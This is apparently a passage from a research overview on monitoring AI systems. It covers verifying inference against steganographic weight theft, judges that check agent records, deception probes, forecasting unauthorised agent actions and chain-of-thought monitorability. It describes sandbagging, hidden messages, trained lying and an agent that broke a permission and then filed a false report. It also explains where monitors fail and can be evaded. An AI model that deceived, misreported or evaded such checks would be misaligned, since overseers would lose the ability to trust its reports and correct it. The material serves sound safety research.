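Watching more details makes it more likely that a leak is in one of them, but also that an innocent change causes a false alarm. Suppose a reply contains ten details, a leak is equally likely to be in any of them, and each detail changes innocently 20% of the time. If leaking and honest replies are equally common, watching one detail gives 54% accuracy, watching four or five gives 58%, and watching all ten gives 55%, so no choice works well. If innocent changes happen only 1% of the time, watching all ten gives 95%. An operator therefore gains most by making honest runs more alike, for instance by comparing only the facts in each reply and not the wording.

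### Checking that a model really wrote a reply

A rerun can also keep every input the same and test whether the recorded model would have produced the recorded text, which is called inference verification. Rinberg and colleagues developed their version to catch a hacked server that uses steganography to hide pieces of the model's weights in its choice of words.

In the earlier example, the software continued "The dog chased" with "cat" if the random number was below 0.659. Suppose the seed in the log gives 0.30, but the reply continues with "ball". The sentence looks normal, since an honest model writes "ball" 24% of the time, but with that seed it should have written "cat". Knowing the seed therefore rules out nearly all the replies an honest model could otherwise have given.

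The check has three steps:

1. A trusted server feeds the whole request and reply into its own copy of the model, which gives the probabilities at every position in one pass. This is several times faster than writing the reply again.
2. The server uses the recorded seed to work out which token the software should have drawn at each position.
3. It compares these tokens with the ones in the reply.

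Small numerical differences between machines complicate the comparison. If the random number is 0.6589, a tiny shift in the probabilities changes the chosen token from "cat" to "ball", so the verifier has to accept either. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, about 2% of tokens were this close to a tie. A position with only one acceptable token can't carry a hidden message, and a position with two can carry at most one bit. If 2% of positions allow two tokens, a 500-token reply can hide at most 10 bits.

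On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier reduced the information a hacked server could hide to less than 0.5% of what it could have hidden otherwise. Stealing the weights would therefore take more than 200 times as long. For a 1 TB model on a server that sends 1,000 GB a day, the time would rise from about one day to more than 200 days.

The paper gives two different false positive rates for this result. The rate is less than 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. Because the verifier classifies single tokens, a 1% rate would cause about five false alarms in a 500-token reply, while a 0.01% rate would cause about one in every 20 such replies.

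The trusted server doesn't need to check every message. A company that sends 1 TB of text a day, at 2 KB per message, sends 500 million messages a day. If 1% of them carried hidden data, a random check of 0.02% of all messages would include about 1,000 messages with hidden data. Which messages are checked has to stay secret, because an attacker who could predict this would hide data only in the unchecked ones.

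Inference verification catches a server that departs from its model. If the model itself has learned to lie or to hide messages, the trusted copy will do the same and the check will pass.

### Exact arithmetic and proofs for customers

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) removes the numerical noise by using only whole numbers in the model's calculations. Two honest machines then agree exactly, so a referee can recompute a few randomly chosen tokens and compare hashes. The method is meant for spot checks because recomputing everything would cancel the saving from using someone else's server. The paper shows that honest machines agree, but it doesn't yet provide a full test for dishonest ones.

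Customers of a commercial model usually can't rerun it, because the company keeps the weights secret. The company could answer some requests with a cheaper model, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that customers can't detect rare substitutions of this kind from the text. It proposes attaching to each reply a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer without learning the weights. Earlier proofs of this kind took hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

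### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker might hide so little in each reply that no single reply looks suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues classified individual tokens and left each company to decide how to combine the results. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest policy, which raises an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. The policy did badly, and in one test it caught none of the simulated attacks and raised an alarm in every honest series of 250 replies. This happened because the rule for classifying tokens counts a token as dangerous only if it ranks low among the model's choices, and only honest noise produced such tokens in that test.

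Counting every mismatch doesn't work either, because 41% to 87% of honest replies contained at least one, depending on the model. The size of the mismatch is more informative, because mismatches in honest replies are common where two tokens are nearly tied and very rare where one is clearly ahead.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore designed a test that works like a series of bets. They first measure how often honest replies contain a large mismatch. Suppose at most 5% do. The monitor starts with £1 and, before each reply, can bet that the reply will contain a large mismatch. The odds are fair for an event with a 5% chance, so the monitor can't expect to profit from an honest server. It raises an alarm if its money ever reaches £200. With an honest server, the chance of this is at most one in 200, however long the betting continues.

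After each reply, the monitor multiplies its money by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the reply has a large mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is the honest rate and λ is the size of the bet. The largest bet the method allows at q = 0.05 is λ = 10. A mismatch then multiplies the money by 10.5, and a reply without one halves it. Three mismatches in a row at this bet would turn £1 into £1,158. The monitor chooses each bet from earlier replies only, and bets nothing if mismatches have been no more common than on an honest server. In practice it runs seven such bets at once, each with a different definition of a large mismatch, and averages the money.

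An ordinary test with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about ten false alarms if applied separately to 1,000 honest replies. The betting test keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 1%, however many replies it checks. Half of that 1% covers the risk that the researchers underestimated the honest rate.

In tests on four models, the monitor caught every simulated attack when the attacker couldn't see the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. It raised no false alarms in 250 honest replies. These results come from reshuffling one set of 250 replies per model, so they are weak evidence of how well the monitor would work on another company's traffic.

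An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught leaks of 0.026 bits per token within 250 replies, but caught only 5.6% of those at 0.010 bits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest runs are noisier, it caught no leaks even at 0.030 bits. At that rate, 250 replies of typical length would leak about 2,100 bits, which is enough for several encryption keys, but stealing a 1 TB model would take far too long.

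The 1% guarantee also holds only if the server was honest when the researchers measured its normal rate, and users' requests and the software stay much the same afterwards. A change in either could cause false alarms, so the operator would have to measure the rate again.

### Judging an agent by its records

AI agents often finish a long task with a message such as "Done, report updated". A judge that reads only this message can't see the report or the steps that produced it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends judges that can gather evidence themselves from files, databases and the results of running code.

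Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues built such a judge, called Sauron, in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026). One model searches the agent's action log and the final state of its files, then proposes claims, each with the exact location of its evidence. A separate checker looks up each location and rejects claims that the source doesn't support. Sauron may base its verdict only on the remaining claims. In one example, a saved report gave total spending at Amazon as $1,147, but the log showed that the agent had retrieved a total of $1,832.48.

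The researchers compared judges on 2,586 requirements from 100 tasks for a personal assistant. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unmet requirements a judge catches with the share of its alerts that are right. A judge that saw only the final answer scored 0.65, one that could also inspect the files scored 0.92, and Sauron scored 0.96. These judges differ in other ways too, so the gaps don't measure the value of the evidence alone. In a separate test, removing the log lowered Sauron's score by 0.15.

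They also inserted faults into records, such as fabricated claims and actions that silently failed. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of clean records. Two other judges that received the full log caught 84% and 74% of the faults, and flagged 13% and 7% of clean records. Both did worst where the agent's account conflicted with the actual state of the files. One of them flagged clean records of this kind far more often than faulty ones.

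Sauron can't use evidence that nobody recorded. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text an agent writes into the record could still mislead Sauron, and they haven't tested it against agents trained to fool it.

### When the evidence is in view and the judge still misses it

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such failures in software projects. In one task, a model had to spot important behaviour that the written requirements didn't mention. In another, it had to find changes that broke the requirements but passed the existing tests. A third task used real sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did.

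The researchers traced the failures of three monitors, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The monitors failed even with help from a tool that organised the evidence by behaviour. Their input contained the necessary evidence in 69% to 81% of failures in the first two tests and in every failure in the real sessions, so better logging alone would not have fixed most of the failures.

Long records made the task harder. In the real sessions, monitors without the tool pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence for 67% of the shortest third of records and 42% of the longest third. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) notes that agents' logs can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that a model that can take in more text doesn't necessarily analyse long logs better.

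Monitors can also raise too many false alarms. In a separate test on real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna with the tool flagged 94% of the sessions that contained a decision the user should hear about, but also 84% of those that didn't, for a balanced accuracy of 55%. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16% respectively, for a balanced accuracy of 69%.

A judge may find the right answer and then abandon it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model had to decide whether an agent had moved customer data into a database. The model queried the database and found strong evidence that the agent had succeeded, but it deferred to an expert's incorrect claim in the prompt that the agent had failed.

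### Legal duties, storage and privacy

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems.

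The shop's assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but doesn't specifically require a record of the random seed. A company could therefore comply with the Act and still be unable to repeat a disputed run.

Storing the text is fairly cheap. A company that sends 1 TB of replies a day would accumulate about 180 TB in six months, and the seeds would add little. To repeat a run, the company also has to keep the old model, the software and a copy of the database as it was at the time.

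Keeping these records can also cause harm. A log of every address the shop's assistant has given out would be far more useful to a thief than one leaked reply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and often to delete it when the person asks. But other legal duties can require companies to keep data longer. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

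The shop could delete the text of each log entry after a few months and keep only a hash. If a customer later produced a saved copy of the entry, the shop could confirm it was genuine, but nobody could rerun the request to find out where the address came from.

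## What do a model's internal states and written reasoning add?

A log can show that a model chose a weak chess move after being threatened in its prompt with deletion for playing too well, but not whether the model had identified a better move, which is the difference between sandbagging and a mistake. Evidence about this may appear in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, or in the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

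### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, often thousands, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, which averaged (1, 2) when the model was honest and (3, 1) when it was deceptive. The simplest training method uses the difference between the averages, (2, −1), as the weights. With b = 0, the honest average scores 2 × 1 − 2 = 0 and the deceptive one scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A new reply with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, so it looks more like the deceptive examples. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best predict the labels of the training examples.

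*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to get labelled examples. Researchers insert a simple factual statement as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe's input might be based on "The blue whale is the", without the next word, "largest" or "smallest". The remaining words are the same both times, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

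To classify a whole reply, researchers average the scores of its tokens and compare the average with a threshold. They often set the threshold so that 1% of replies to everyday requests exceed it. The false positive rate is then 1% on such replies, but it may be higher or lower on other replies.

### An early result and its correction

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe of this kind caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false positives. Their tests included models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests. Cooney and colleagues could later reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens exceeded it, instead of 1% of whole replies. When they corrected the threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

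Suppose a researcher makes this mistake by setting a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed, using 95 honest replies of 200 tokens each and 5 of 10 tokens each. If the short replies have the highest scores, the threshold would be below those scores, because the short replies contain only about 0.3% of all tokens. The probe would flag all five short replies, giving a false positive rate of at least 5% of replies.

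### Prompted lies and trained lies

A model that lies because its prompt says to may differ internally from one that learned to lie in training. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on both kinds of lie:

- **Apollo probe:** the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which reads activations throughout the reply.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** a new method that asks the model whether it just lied and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no".
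- **Unrelated questions:** a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in response to 50 unrelated follow-up questions.
- **Reasoning judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning but not the operator's prompt.

For the prompted lies, the researchers used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then added prompts that encouraged honesty or induced lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They tested 31 openly available models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

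The trained lies come from 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known bad behaviour. They are based on two versions of Qwen and cover seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One is doing badly on maths questions in English but answering normally in other languages. Another is giving uncritical praise to users who appear to be Anthropic researchers. The models discuss these behaviours in their written reasoning but deny them in their replies.

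To get evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said, the researchers discarded examples where the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, then checked whether the belief affected other tasks. The models that underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions, including puzzles that disguised the maths in words. One version of Qwen with a hidden belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of new cases, and the other did so in 78%. A model could hold a belief and still score below 100%, because it could answer many of the questions without using the belief.

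The researchers then asked each model about its hidden behaviour and about things it had no reason to hide, such as the user's hair colour. The detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on the lies these models were trained to tell than on lies the original models were prompted to tell.

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
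|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was near chance, partly because its threshold came from everyday replies and didn't suit these conversations.

To test whether training had caused the decline, the researchers also prompted the original models to hide a belief about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly here too, so they seem to be poor at detecting this kind of lie even in models without that training. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 85%, which suggests that training had weakened the signal it relies on.

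### Why the reasoning judge's score is flattering

The reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 82% on the trained lies, the best of the four. But the researchers had kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the belief, so the result doesn't show how well the judge would do with a model that left its belief out of its reasoning. They also didn't train any model to evade the detectors.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for a lie detector. The first is to support a developer's claim, which might be that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a certain harmful goal. No current detector is reliable enough for that. Even on lies that models were prompted to tell, the best detector that didn't use the model's written reasoning reached only 91% for GLM 5.1, one of the models they tested. The second use is less demanding. The detector would be one clue among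 many in an audit, where it could help even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically.

Training a model against a lie detector can teach it to be honest or to evade the detector. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that the outcome depended partly on how many lies the detector caught.

### Probes for particular kinds of deception

The results may be uneven partly because deception takes many forms. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and none of the other factors accounted for more than 3%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

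The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They compared the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Single probe with the best average on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on part of the MASK benchmark, where the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. Targeted training made little difference on a dataset where the prompt openly told the model to lie, because the standard probe already scored 0.984.

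The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, while an operator would have to choose in advance. In tests on synthetic data, targeted probes often beat the standard one when the type of deception was known beforehand. Natarajan and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception concern them most and use probes that target them. Running many probes at once would accumulate false positives.

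Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies in these datasets, but the probes may have learned features of each dataset instead of deception itself. More varied training data may not solve this. When Cooney and colleagues tried the training sets from Natarajan and colleagues' study, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 84% to 81%.

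### Forecasting unauthorised actions

A probe can also read an agent's activations before the agent acts. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tested this with pairs of simulated tasks that differed in one fact, which determined whether an important action was allowed. In one pair, an agent had to reduce a company's cloud bill, and the obvious way was to stop an expensive group of computers. In one version a record said this was allowed, and in the other the record said it wasn't.

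In one run, the agent read that it was not allowed to stop the computers and stopped them anyway. It then asked for permission as if they were still running. The owner refused, and the agent reported that it couldn't reduce the bill because permission had been denied. Someone who read only the report would think the agent had behaved carefully.

Across three models, 70% of the reports that followed such a late request were false, compared with 8% of the reports after other knowing violations. Much of this gap comes from differences between the models, because one of them often made late requests and about 70% of its reports were false with or without one. Within the same model and type of task, a false report was about 2.8 times as likely after a late request.

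Fayyazi and colleagues trained probes on four openly available models to predict both the violation and the false report. To make sure the probes did more than recognise risky actions, they included examples where the same action was allowed. They compared the probes with a classifier trained on the agent's text and with a language model that read the agent's written reasoning.

| What the detector had to forecast, and when | Probe AUROC | Text classifier AUROC | Language model AUROC |
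|---|---|---|---|
| A violation, just after the agent read the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| A violation, just before the action | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| A false report, with no pressure on the agent to hide its reasoning | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
| A false report, after instructions to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

The probe did slightly better than the other detectors just after the agent read the fact, before it had written a plan. Once the plan was in the text, the others did about as well. When the agent was under pressure to hide its reasoning, the probe clearly beat the language model, but its lead over the text classifier could be due to chance. The probe's speed advantage is more certain, since it scored an action in less than a tenth of a second, while the language model took about 33 seconds.

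The researchers also used the probe to prevent violations. At the first alarm in a task, they altered the agent's activations and had it redo the step. At later alarms, the system asked an approver before running the action. With Gemma 4, this reduced the share of forbidden tasks that ended in a violation from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed its authorised work. With gpt-oss, the share fell only from 78% to 60%. The approver was a program that applied the correct permission rule, so a human approver might do worse.

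Checking only one action was much less effective. In 70% of the cases where the check stopped Gemma 4 from committing a violation, the agent committed it later.

### What no internal signal can show

Fayyazi and colleagues prove that no monitor can forecast a violation better than chance before the agent has read the fact that makes the action forbidden. Each task has two versions, which begin with the same instructions, tools and random seed but differ in that fact. Until the agent reads it, it has received the same text in both versions, so it also writes the same text. Its activations are identical too, because the model computes them from that text and its fixed weights. Any monitor must therefore give both versions the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. In the experiments, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.51 before the agent read the fact and 0.77 to 0.95 afterwards.

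The limit applies to the shop's assistant as well. Suppose a database fault puts another customer's address, 14 Mill Lane, under this customer's name. The assistant receives the same text it would if this customer lived there, so its activations are also the same. No probe of those activations can detect the leak, but checking the address against another source might.

A test with simulated airline customers shows the same problem. The model gpt-oss sometimes cancelled reservations against the airline's policy, and in two thirds of these cases it had never read the reservation. A probe that screened its actions did not reduce violations, which occurred in 14.2% of runs without it and 15.0% with it. When the tested models had seen that an action was forbidden, they went ahead in only 1 of 95 cases.

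A probe can also fail because the model believes something false. In another test, attackers hid instructions in the results of an agent's tools and signed them with the user's name. The agents took these for the user's wishes. The probe trained on the earlier tasks flagged only 7% of the resulting actions for gpt-oss and 9% for Gemma 4. After the researchers retrained it on 29 tasks from the new setting, it flagged 89% and 88%, with false alarms on 10% of harmless actions.

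### Fetching the fact before acting

If the decisive fact is missing, the system can look it up before the agent acts, which Fayyazi and colleagues call verify-before-act. In the cloud example, before running the command, the system would check whether stopping the computers is allowed.

The researchers combined this check with a detector that reads the model's activations. With Gemma 4, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.96 on violations where the agent had seen the fact, and the check covered 99% of those where the agent hadn't. With gpt-oss, the detector reached 0.78, but a placebo version reached 0.76, so there is little evidence that gpt-oss's own activations helped. A detector using Qwen3.8's activations as it read gpt-oss's transcripts reached 0.86, which was 0.28 above the placebo. The paper doesn't explain what the placebo was, so it is hard to tell which other explanations the comparison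 rules out.

In a live trial with gpt-oss, the combined system reduced violations from 13.7% to 4.2%. It also lowered the agent's task success rate by 4.6 percentage points, more than the researchers had considered acceptable.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning can show, in readable form, what an agent knew. Before the agent in the cloud example stopped the computers, it wrote "even though stop allowed: no, we need permission." This makes an innocent oversight unlikely, although the final report is consistent with one.

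*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for a model's written reasoning to be useful to a monitor. The model must be unable to do complex tasks without writing out its reasoning, the text must be readable, and it must reflect the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must also be able to recognise harmful behaviour in the reasoning, and the reasoning must provide information that the model's actions don't.

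*A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, August 2026) found that about 77% of the cases in which coding agents had cheated on a task were identifiable from the actions alone, while the other 23% were visible only in the reasoning. A monitor could therefore catch about 77% of cases overall while missing every case visible only in the reasoning.

Reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this can happen, each of which needs a different test.

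| How the reasoning misleads | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes a plausible justification | Add a hint to the prompt that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs to write the extra tokens to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see how the answer changes |
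| The choice of words carries a hidden message | Paraphrase the reasoning and check whether performance falls |

The model that chose the starred answer without mentioning the star would fail the hint test. The loan summaries showed that paraphrasing is an unreliable test.

Written reasoning has recently become less informative in some leading models. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's report from September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models." The model could do many more tasks without written reasoning and had much more control over what it wrote when it did reason in writing. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models but that its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier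 version.

A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to hide something. The three companies also use different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable. Outside researchers often can't check these results because companies restrict access to the full reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on it. Some companies have shared their models' full reasoning with the evaluator METR under agreed terms.

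If models start doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, monitors will depend more on activations. They could still run probes on these activations, but the results on trained lies show that probes can't yet replace written reasoning.

### Marking text with the internal state behind it

Whoever runs a model normally keeps its activations and full reasoning, so someone who receives only the text can't examine them. *Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) tested whether the text itself could carry evidence of one internal state. Belay, an independent researcher, calls this computational provenance. In the August 2026 demonstration, two computations give the same answer by different routes, and the wording of the report shows which route the model took.

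The model receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 15. It computes two internal states, z₂ and z₃, and then an answer, y:

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

y = z₃ mod 8.

"Mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), z₂ is 4. Then 5 × 4 + 1 = 21, so z₃ is 5 and the answer is 5.

Belay then runs the same input again but replaces z₂ with 12. This gives 5 × 12 + 1 = 61, so z₃ is 13. Dividing 13 by 8 leaves a remainder of 5, so the answer is the same. This holds for every input, because adding 8 to z₂ always changes z₃ by 8, and the final step removes that difference. A reader who sees only "5" can't tell whether the model used 4 or 12 for z₂.

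To make the difference visible, trusted software records z₂ as the model uses it and protects the record with a secret key. Other software then writes short reports about the calculation. The reports have fixed contents, but the software can choose between words such as "here" and "now". As in a watermark, it slightly favours some words over others, and the recorded value of z₂ determines which. A detector compares the wording with the patterns for all 16 possible values.

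Belay tested a simple network and a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For each network, the detector identified the correct state in both runs of every pair, across 128 pairs in a public test and 128 in a separate, sealed test. Changing z₂ also changed z₃ as predicted, so the recorded state affected the computation.

The demonstration is far from a real language model. Its transformer has about 546,000 parameters and was built so that every answer has to pass through z₂ and z₃. The reports follow a fixed template, and nobody has tested whether the pattern survives paraphrasing or works in free text. The method also requires trusting the key holder and the software that records the state. According to Belay, a separate signed record would be simpler and provide stronger evidence where one can accompany the text.

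Belay also trained three transformers to give the right answer without teaching them z₂ or z₃. All three were always right, but linear probes at 20 places in one of them didn't recover z₂ well enough to use. The best probe identified the value of z₂ 23.8% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The model may represent z₂ in a form that a linear probe can't recover, or it may solve the problem differently.

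To apply the method to the chess example, researchers would first have to find an internal state that corresponds to knowing the better move, then show that changing this state changes the model's reply.
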